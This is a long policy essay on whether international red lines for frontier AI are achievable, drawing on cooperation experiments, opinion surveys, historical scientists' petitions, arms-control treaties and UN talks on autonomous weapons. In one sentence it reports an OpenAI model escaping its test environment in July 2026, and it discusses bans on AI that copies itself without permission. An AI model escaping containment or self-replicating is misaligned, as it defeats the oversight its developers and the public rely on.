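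Groups that know exactly where the danger point lies can still fail to avoid it when the target is demanding. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online, put them into groups of five, and gave each person 40 tokens to contribute over ten rounds. When groups knew they needed 100 tokens, half of what they had, all of them succeeded. When they knew they needed 150, only 64% did. Among groups told that the danger point was somewhere between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150.

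Hurlstone and colleagues also tested late warnings, which matter for AI because some people expect a serious accident to persuade governments to accept limits. Groups started out believing that the danger point was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that it was higher, between 135 and 165 for some groups and between 145 and 155 for others. Contributions rose sharply, but only 28% and 36% of groups reached 150. By then, they had little room to catch up. A group that had contributed 60 tokens in the first half needed 90 more, and the rules let it contribute at most 100.

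Their results were less bleak when the danger point was uncertain but the target was easier. Of the groups that believed throughout that the danger point was between 50 and 150, 80% paid at least 100 tokens, although this gave them only an even chance of safety. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain danger point than when they face none. So warnings about AI may well produce some restraint, but not enough.

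### Which treaties people support

In democracies, a treaty also needs voters' support. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can tell how much each feature changes support. Respondents in France, Germany, the UK and the US compared climate agreements that differed in cost, how countries shared that cost, how many countries took part and the penalty for missing a target.

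People preferred agreements that cost less, divided costs according to familiar ideas of fairness, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. These preferences were similar in all four countries, but overall support differed. In the US, changes to the design raised support from 29% to 47%, still short of a majority.

People may prefer wide participation and still be willing to act without it. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) found surprisingly few people who wanted their country to cut emissions only if others did. In a poll covering the US and 12 European countries, 79% wanted to do as much as possible even if others did less. In another covering 16 countries, most of them developing, 86% wanted action with or without a global agreement, and 8% wanted it only if there was one.

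They then asked 708 American adults what the US should do in five situations, from a large rise in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large fall. They scored the answers from −100 (a large increase in American use) to 100 (a large cut). The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and over 70 if they made large ones. It did not fall if other countries burned more. The sample came from an online work platform and leaned heavily Democratic, but Republicans showed the same pattern.

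This is a problem for the theory that the threat of renewed racing deters rivals from cheating. If voters do not want to retaliate by polluting more, a government's threat to do so is less believable. But Tingley and Tomz also found substantial support for economic sanctions on polluters and for publicly shaming them, especially when the polluter was breaking a treaty. A binding limit on AI may therefore attract more domestic support for punishing violators than a political declaration would.

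Other countries' efforts seem to matter more when people are asked about a particular cost. For *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the UK about a carbon tax. People were more willing to bear the cost if other countries contributed too, according to ECONtribute, Bechtel's research cluster. This is compatible with what Tingley and Tomz found, since someone can want their country to act regardless of what others do and still accept a higher bill when others are paying.

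Willingness to act alone on climate probably carries over poorly to AI, because a country that stops developing frontier AI on its own may not reduce the danger at all, whereas one that cuts its emissions still reduces warming a little.

### Two experiments on AI agreements

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, ran a conjoint experiment with 45,135 people in the US, China, India, Japan, Germany and the UK in the summer of 2024. Their proposals for global AI agreements varied in four ways:

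- the number of participating countries, from 40 to 160 out of 195;
- who led the drafting: the UN, the US, China, the EU, or India and Brazil;
- enforcement, which could be global, multilateral, domestic or absent;
- the subject, such as autonomous weapons, misinformation, job losses or personal data.

Wide participation had the strongest effect. People also preferred the UN to lead and favoured some form of enforcement, much as they had for climate agreements. The researchers chart the effects without giving figures. The effects look modest, because the scales run from roughly 40% to 55% of choices, and 50% would mean that a feature made no difference.

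Respondents most preferred agreements on personal data, even though they named autonomous weapons and job losses most often when asked what worried them about AI. Gallego and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that people may think international rules would work better for privacy. If so, the public may most readily support agreements on subjects other than the red-line risks that worry scientists most.

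Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose one if it was international instead of national, though this effect was larger for AI in war.

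That small preference for international rules was absent in the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. The Chinese preference for safety was also not statistically significant. About four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same among those who passed.

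Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary how many countries joined or what happened to those that cheated, so their experiment shows little about which treaty would win support. It does suggest that campaigners would do better to present a red line as a safety measure than as international cooperation, at least in Washington and Beijing.

### From players to powers

In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepts that real climate summits are more complicated than his game, but is convinced that it captures the basic interaction. The general finding that people cooperate more when danger is likely and its location is known fits the theory well enough to take seriously. The success rates deserve less confidence because they depend on the sums and targets that researchers choose, which Hurlstone and colleagues warn are extremely difficult to match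 to real negotiations.

The players were mostly students risking a few tens of euros. A student who held back payment saved a little money but gained no power over the others, whereas a state that cheated on an AI limit might. The researchers also counted every payment accurately, so nobody could cheat in secret, but compliance with an AI limit would be harder to track.

The players also did not start out as enemies. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li found in parallel surveys that Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. A player who expects betrayal has little reason to contribute, even when the danger point is known.

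The surveys have a different weakness: choosing a treaty on a screen has no consequences for respondents. Conjoint experiments have closely reproduced the results of real popular votes, according to *International climate adaptation assistance*, a study of Swiss opinion. But the survey respondents had not heard months of campaigning against the treaty from companies and politicians, and few governments would put an AI treaty to a popular vote.

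States have some advantages over the players in these experiments. Most of the players could make only non-binding promises, while governments can sign binding limits, send inspectors, offer side payments and punish cheats. Barrett and Dannenberg's games also required ten people to cooperate, whereas a limit on frontier AI could begin with two governments.

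## What became of earlier petitions and declarations

Scientists and campaigners have asked governments to limit dangerous technologies since the first atomic bomb. Some appeals never reached the people making the decision. Others led to treaties within a few years, although states exempted what they most wanted to keep.

### The atomic scientists of 1945

In June 1945, seven scientists on the secret US bomb project, including Franck and Hughes, sent *The Franck Report* to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan could ruin the chance of an international agreement on nuclear weapons, because other countries would no longer trust the US. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to America's allies in a desert or on a barren island.

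James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. It is uncertain whether Stimson saw the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). But in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), von Hippel and Yoshida write that Stimson responded to it by asking four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, for their view. The four saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They had considered whether a demonstration would end the war, whereas Franck's group wanted one to prepare for arms control afterwards. The four did recommend telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, according to the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945).

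In July the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition arguing that the US could not justify atomic attacks unless it had first published its terms for peace and given Japan a chance to surrender. It gathered 67 signatures at Oak Ridge and 69 in Chicago. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and then held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as "Secret", and President Truman never saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Secrecy also limited the number of possible signers, since many people on the project did not know they were building a bomb.

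Neither appeal changed the decision, but Franck's committee became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published a censored version of the report in 1946. Von Hippel and Yoshida think that even if Stimson had agreed to a demonstration, Stalin's paranoia might have led to an arms race anyway, and that without Hiroshima the taboo against using nuclear weapons might have been weaker.

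Today's AI scientists can at least publish their warnings. But as in Franck's case, equally eminent colleagues can give governments the opposite advice.

### A manifesto and a back channel

The philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war in a BBC broadcast in December 1954. The following July he released the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to meet and assess the danger. Governments did not give up war. President Eisenhower also failed that summer when he proposed, twelve days after the manifesto's release, that the US and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet government rejected the idea within two weeks, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023).

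The scientists did meet, in July 1957, in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists a rare way to talk about nuclear weapons. Their best-known claim to influence is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. American participants argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Soviet scientists were sceptical at first, but several who had access to the Soviet leadership changed their minds.

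Historians are cautious about how much the Pugwash Conferences mattered. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, though many of the relevant records are still classified. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the Soviet archives, found a report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group particularly valuable (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, *Article Review Forum No. 852*, 2019). But its author was trying to justify continued government support, and so had a reason to exaggerate the group's influence.

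Participants were supposed to speak as individuals, but the Chinese government controlled its delegation and the US State Department sometimes restricted American scientists' contacts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which also bring together Chinese and Western scientists, could face similar pressures. If so, the scientists' statements would be less independent as scientific judgements but better evidence of what their governments might accept.

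### Pauling's petition and the test ban

By the mid-1950s nuclear testing had become a public health issue. In 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll, about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The US, the Soviet Union and the UK conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the fallout was harmful. In 2001 a tentative US government study concluded that the fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

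In June 1957, the chemist Linus Pauling published an appeal by American scientists to stop nuclear tests. Eisenhower complained about scientists "out of their own field of competence", according to the National Library of Medicine. In January 1958, Pauling gave the UN a petition signed by 9,235 scientists from around the world. It called for an immediate international agreement to stop testing and argued that control was feasible while only three countries had the bomb. One signer, the biologist Kenneth Thimann, told The Harvard Crimson that tests were a good thing to restrict because any breach "could be readily observed".

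Thimann was right about tests in the atmosphere, but underground tests were harder to detect. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated. But they could not agree on inspections to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. The US first wanted 20 a year and was eventually willing to consider five or six, while the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", an example of the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

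The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the US followed within weeks. They tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-founded the anti-testing group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the conciliatory speech Kennedy gave in June 1963, according to Wittner's *Looking Back*. Eight weeks later the US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

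The missile crisis made both leaders more eager for a treaty, but it did not settle the dispute over inspections. They avoided that dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Each side could monitor for the banned tests from outside the other's territory, and the US military agreed to support the treaty on condition that underground testing continued.

Officials who worked on the treaty gave the protesters much of the credit. Glenn Seaborg, who had served on Franck's committee and chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, cited persistent pressure from leaders and movements around the world. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, mainly credited SANE, Pauling and Women Strike for Peace, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. In 1962, Women Strike for Peace had sent 50 women to Geneva to lobby negotiators, according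 to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*.

The declassified documents that Burr and Montford collected show other motives. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop or isolate China. The Soviet Union worried about a West German bomb. Eisenhower saw the propaganda value of a moratorium in 1954, three years before Pauling's appeal. Public pressure helps explain why governments wanted a test ban, but military interests better explain why they chose a partial one.

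China and France did not sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. The signatories moved their tests underground. Popular pressure faded once fallout stopped being a major public concern, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*. Countries did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996. The US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

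### The nuclear freeze

The largest of these campaigns, for a nuclear freeze, failed to get what it asked for. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, who ran a small American defence research institute, called on the US and the Soviet Union to adopt a mutual, verifiable freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters supported a freeze in most of the states that put the question on the ballot that year. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. The Reagan administration opposed a freeze throughout, arguing that it would lock in Soviet advantages.

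The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to abolish their intermediate-range missiles. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) cites the treaty as an example of politicians listening to scientists, which he thinks is more likely when the public is engaged. Wittner also gives the movement considerable credit. Other historians put more weight on Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, on the cost of the arms race, or on Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons. These explanations are compatible, because protest may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate without making the Soviet Union more willing to accept his terms.

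The freeze is a discouraging precedent for a general halt to frontier AI. The public understood the freeze and it applied equally to both rivals, but it would have stopped work that both governments considered essential to their security. The 1987 treaty was much narrower, though it went further than a freeze by destroying existing weapons.

### Scientists who paused their own research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter rules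 for more dangerous experiments. Some experiments would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

That was faster than any treaty described here. The scientists were asking for a short pause in their own work, and the funding agency could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. A voluntary pause by academics could do nothing about the secret programme the Soviet Union was then building to use the same methods for weapons.

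Berg wrote in 2008 that this approach works only while publicly funded scientists lead a field, and that it is too late once company scientists dominate. Company scientists now clearly dominate frontier AI. An agreement among AI researchers could still influence their employers, but researchers who broke it would not risk losing a grant.

Biologists had less success with a later appeal. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, Berg among them, called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing, in which the changes pass to later generations. They suggested that governments voluntarily forbid its clinical use for perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Others in the field opposed the idea because they preferred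 regulation or thought a moratorium would be hard to lift.

Governments never adopted the moratorium. But a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries in 2020 that prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions. Many of those bans were older than the appeal and so did not result from it. Still, they show that a prohibition can be widespread without a treaty, at least for something few governments want to do.

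### The cloning declaration

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning as having "established a crucial global norm", but the declaration's history is much less encouraging.

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby. Hardly any government defended the practice. But the US, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, Belgium and others wanted to allow. In 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. Governments eventually gave up on a treaty, and in March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity". The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions.

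Britain, China, France, India and Japan voted against the UN's 2005 Declaration on Human Cloning, although France had helped start the effort that led to it. Britain said it would continue to allow research cloning. No credible reports of a cloned baby have appeared since, though cloning is also difficult and dangerous, and few people want it.

The same thing could happen to AI red lines. Many governments might agree to ban AI that copies itself without permission, for example, but refuse a text that also restricted AI research. Barrett's idea of separate agreements would help. A narrow treaty on reproductive cloning might well have passed if its supporters could have kept the dispute over medical research out of it.

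### Blinding lasers and landmines

At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem of lasers that blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study the injuries such weapons would cause. The US resisted a ban but changed its position in 1995, and states adopted a binding prohibition that October. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have since joined it.

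States agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies had come to depend on them, although the US had several laser programmes and a Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser for sale. The US military also gave up little that it valued, because the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies can keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damage eyes.

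Landmines were already in use worldwide and killed or maimed thousands of civilians a year. Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. A study of past wars, published by the ICRC in 1996, found that anti-personnel mines had limited military value, and serving and retired officers endorsed it. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated outside the usual UN disarmament forum, where any state could have blocked a treaty, and 122 countries signed in December 1997.

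The US stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty after failing to win an exception for the Korean peninsula. China, Russia, India and Pakistan have not joined either. The treaty's parties have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, however, five states close to Russia have left the mine ban treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five said they needed to be able to use mines against a possible Russian attack. Ukraine has announced that it is suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for this.

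These withdrawals were legal, because a party may leave on six months' notice unless it is at war when the notice expires. If an AI treaty had the same clause, that much warning might not be enough for the other parties, since a lead in AI could become decisive within months. The withdrawals also suggest that years of membership do not by themselves make a state willing to keep a limit. Finland had joined only in 2012, when an attack seemed unlikely, and left when the weapon seemed useful again.

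### With and without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. Scientists including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that such weapons added little to a country that already had nuclear ones, and might encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It banned countries from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but had no inspectors.

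The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its biological weapons programme. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

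Parties to the convention later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The US rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought the inspections could expose defence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and chemical plants. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none ever has. By July 2023, the parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes in total.

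A state that destroys its declared chemical weapons may still have undeclared ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stockpile less than a year earlier, denied it.

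Inspections made cheating harder to hide and easier to punish, though they did not prevent it. Members of the OPCW, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. By contrast, the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, for well over a decade without any penalty under that treaty.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of inspections, because chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones. A military stockpile of chemical weapons weighs thousands of tonnes, while a small laboratory can grow dangerous microbes and destroy them before inspectors arrive. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when Russia and the US both wanted to get rid of ageing stocks. Limits on training AI in large data centres may be closer to the chemical case, but a ban on dangerous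 uses of a model already copied to many computers would be more like the biological one.

### Who stayed outside

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites several of these treaties, among others, to argue that international limits are possible. The treaties it lists do exist, but it says little about how well states have kept them. It presents the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that cooperation is possible "despite mutual distrust and hostility" and leaves out the Soviet programme that violated it. It also places the convention at the height of the Cold War, although states signed it in April 1972, when tensions were easing, weeks before the ABM Treaty.

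The organisers do acknowledge that the largest military powers refused to join the treaties on landmines and on prohibiting nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | In force since | Major or nuclear-armed powers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | China, France, North Korea |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
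| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Israel |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1989 | none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Israel (signed only), North Korea |
| Ban on blinding lasers | 1998 | no permanent member of the Security Council |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999 | US, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2021 | all nine nuclear-armed states |
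| High Seas Treaty | 2026 | Russia; the US has only signed |

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the weakest precedent for frontier AI, because no nuclear-armed state has accepted it. The High Seas Treaty took almost two decades of talks and mainly sets conservation rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more relevant, since most countries have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. But it let five states keep theirs in exchange for a vague promise to work towards disarmament. An AI equivalent might let the US and China continue while everyone else held back, which is not what the Global Call proposes.

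The Montreal Protocol is the strongest case for optimism. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol two years later. Every UN member has joined. DuPont, the largest American producer, resisted for years but came to support international limits as it developed substitutes it could sell.

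### What the successes shared

| Appeal | Request | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and Szilard, 1945 | Demonstrate the bomb or warn Japan first | Rejected or never delivered | none |
| Russell and Einstein, 1955 | Settle disputes peacefully; scientists to meet | Pugwash conferences; possible influence on the ABM Treaty | 2 years; 17 years |
| Pauling, 1957 | Stop all nuclear tests | Ban on all but underground tests | 6 years |
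| Berg, 1974 | Pause risky DNA experiments | Pause kept, then safety rules | 2 years |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980 | Halt testing, production and deployment | No freeze; treaty abolishing one class of missile | 7 years |
| Blinding lasers, 1986 | Ban the weapon | Binding ban | 9 years |
| Landmines, 1992 | Ban the weapon | Binding ban, with recent withdrawals | 5 years |
| Human cloning, 2001 | Ban reproductive cloning by treaty | Non-binding declaration | under 4 years |
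| Gene editing, 2019 | Moratorium on clinical use | No international moratorium | none |

The fastest binding treaty covered here took five years from the start of the campaign, while the Global Call allowed 15 months. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, lists how quickly governments can negotiate red lines as an open question. These cases suggest that the Call's timetable would have been exceptionally short even with willing governments.

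Low military value is the explanation that best fits these results. Governments gave up blinding lasers, landmines they did not expect to need, and atmospheric tests they could replace with underground ones. They did not give up the bomb in 1945 or accept a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. But it is easy to assume in hindsight that whatever a government gave up had little military value. The US military had wanted atmospheric tests and laser weapons, and the ICRC had to work to persuade officers that they could do without mines. So campaigners may be able to change how militarily useful a weapon seems.

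Substitutes made several earlier limits less burdensome. DuPont, for example, could sell its replacements for CFCs to the same customers. For AI, human-supervised research could partly replace research that AI systems do on their own, and narrower tools could replace some general-purpose systems. Whether these substitutes are good enough depends on how much slower or less capable they are, since a company that slowed its AI research might lose its customers to a rival.

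Visible harm helped to build public opposition to nuclear fallout and landmines. It was not essential, because states banned blinding lasers before they had injured many soldiers. But the public could easily imagine being blinded, and doctors could describe exactly what would happen. Loss of control over AI is harder to picture. An OpenAI model's escape from its test environment in July 2026 made it more concrete, but produced no photographs of injured people like those the landmine campaign had.

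Canada and Sweden show how useful a sponsor state can be, because it can convene negotiations that campaigners cannot. But the effort on cloning had two influential sponsors and still produced no treaty. Canada succeeded partly by going ahead without the great powers, an approach that would be much less effective for limiting frontier AI.

A crisis can make leaders more willing to compromise, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962, but they still need terms that both sides can accept. The US had proposed a ban on all but underground nuclear tests as early as 1959, so a draft was available when leaders became more willing to compromise. He Jiankui's announcement of gene-edited babies caused a scandal but did not produce an international moratorium. An AI accident may therefore create demand for a treaty without producing one, unless diplomats have already worked out the definitions and how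 to verify compliance.

By these standards, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons looks rather like the ban on blinding lasers. So does a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, because few governments would want systems they could not control. A strict limit on recursive self-improvement is closer to the nuclear freeze, because it would hold back the technology that rivals consider most valuable.

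### Few cases and slow norms

These nine appeals prove little. Historians write about appeals that were famous or successful, and counting the thousands of forgotten petitions would probably make the record look worse. With so few cases and five possible explanations, it is also easy to find a pattern that would disappear in a larger sample. Statistical studies of many treaties can reduce this problem, but they show less about how an appeal becomes a treaty.

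These cases mainly rule out simple claims. The test ban followed years of protest by scientists, so governments do not always ignore them. Treaties do not always change conduct either, since the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned such weapons.

Supporters of appeals can also reply that an appeal shouldn't be judged by whether it produces a treaty by a certain date, because it can help build a norm, a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, long before governments make that norm binding. Poison gas is their best example. In 1899 states renounced shells designed to spread it, but they used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. They banned its use again in 1925, and agreed to give up the weapons themselves only in 1993. Each agreement helped later campaigners.

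This reply can be used to excuse any failure, because a petition that achieves nothing can always be described as an early step towards something. The reply is more convincing when conduct changes before there is a treaty, as when a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui despite the lack of an international moratorium. Even a secret violation can be weak evidence of a norm, because a government that saw nothing wrong with a weapon would have less reason to hide it, but that government still has the weapon.

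The Global Call argues for acting by the end of 2026 because waiting could leave less room for effective intervention. Slow norm-building is hard to reconcile with that argument. If AI develops as quickly as many of the signers fear, a treaty that takes decades to grow out of a norm will come too late. Slow norm-building is more reassuring to people who think the danger is further away, but they also have less reason to support urgent limits.

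## The campaign against autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon uses its sensors to pick targets and attacks them without a person approving each strike. One sample red line in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would ban such weapons if they kill without meaningful human control. Governments have discussed limits on them at the UN since 2014, longer than limits on any other use of AI, but still have no binding rule.

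### From a campaign to an expert group

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Some of the organisers had worked on the landmine ban, but this time they wanted a treaty before armies had large numbers of the weapons. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and diplomats held the first talks in Geneva in May 2014.

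The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty to which the parties add protocols, each regulating one kind of weapon. One of the five protocols so far bans blinding lasers, according to Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold covers the talks in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The signers, who included Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, argued that such weapons were years away, not decades, and would spread easily because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or expensive materials.

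Diplomats moved more slowly. The CCW's parties set up a formal expert group only in December 2016, and it had to cancel its first meeting because states had not paid their contributions. One difficulty was defining an autonomous weapon. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and the states that own them did not want a broad definition to ban them.

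In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. They agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and prohibit nothing that was previously legal.

### One objection is enough

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so they adopt a text only if none of them objects. If each party had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Governments do influence each other, but a single determined government can still block a text.

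Consensus also weakens the texts that do pass. If the talks fail, a government that dislikes the treaty remains unbound, while the treaty's supporters lose years of work, so the supporters have reason to keep making concessions until the least willing state can accept the text. Defenders of consensus reply that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, and that a treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to join it. But consensus also lets a state that would never join stop the others from using the CCW to negotiate a treaty among themselves.

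The US has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, that each state should apply it through its own controls, and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. In 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It has said that new rules are premature as long as states disagree about definitions, and has suggested that automated weapons might make fewer mistakes than people.

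India has also called a treaty premature. It worried that restrictions could keep developing countries from getting technology with civilian uses, and it wanted the issue to stay in the CCW instead of moving to the UN General Assembly.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban and still build almost any weapon it might want.

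### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, where states decide by vote. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. The first resolution followed within weeks. The figures below are from the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member.

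| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Move to negotiations on an instrument in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support held steady while the requests became more demanding, which suggests that the support was more than politeness. The opposition changed more. In 2023 Russia and India voted against and the US voted in favour, but in October 2026 the five opponents were the US, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

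For this one red line, the 2026 resolution came close to meeting the more modest of the Global Call's two targets, an Assembly resolution inviting negotiations. But it did not require the CCW's parties to start negotiating.

### Meanwhile, on the battlefield

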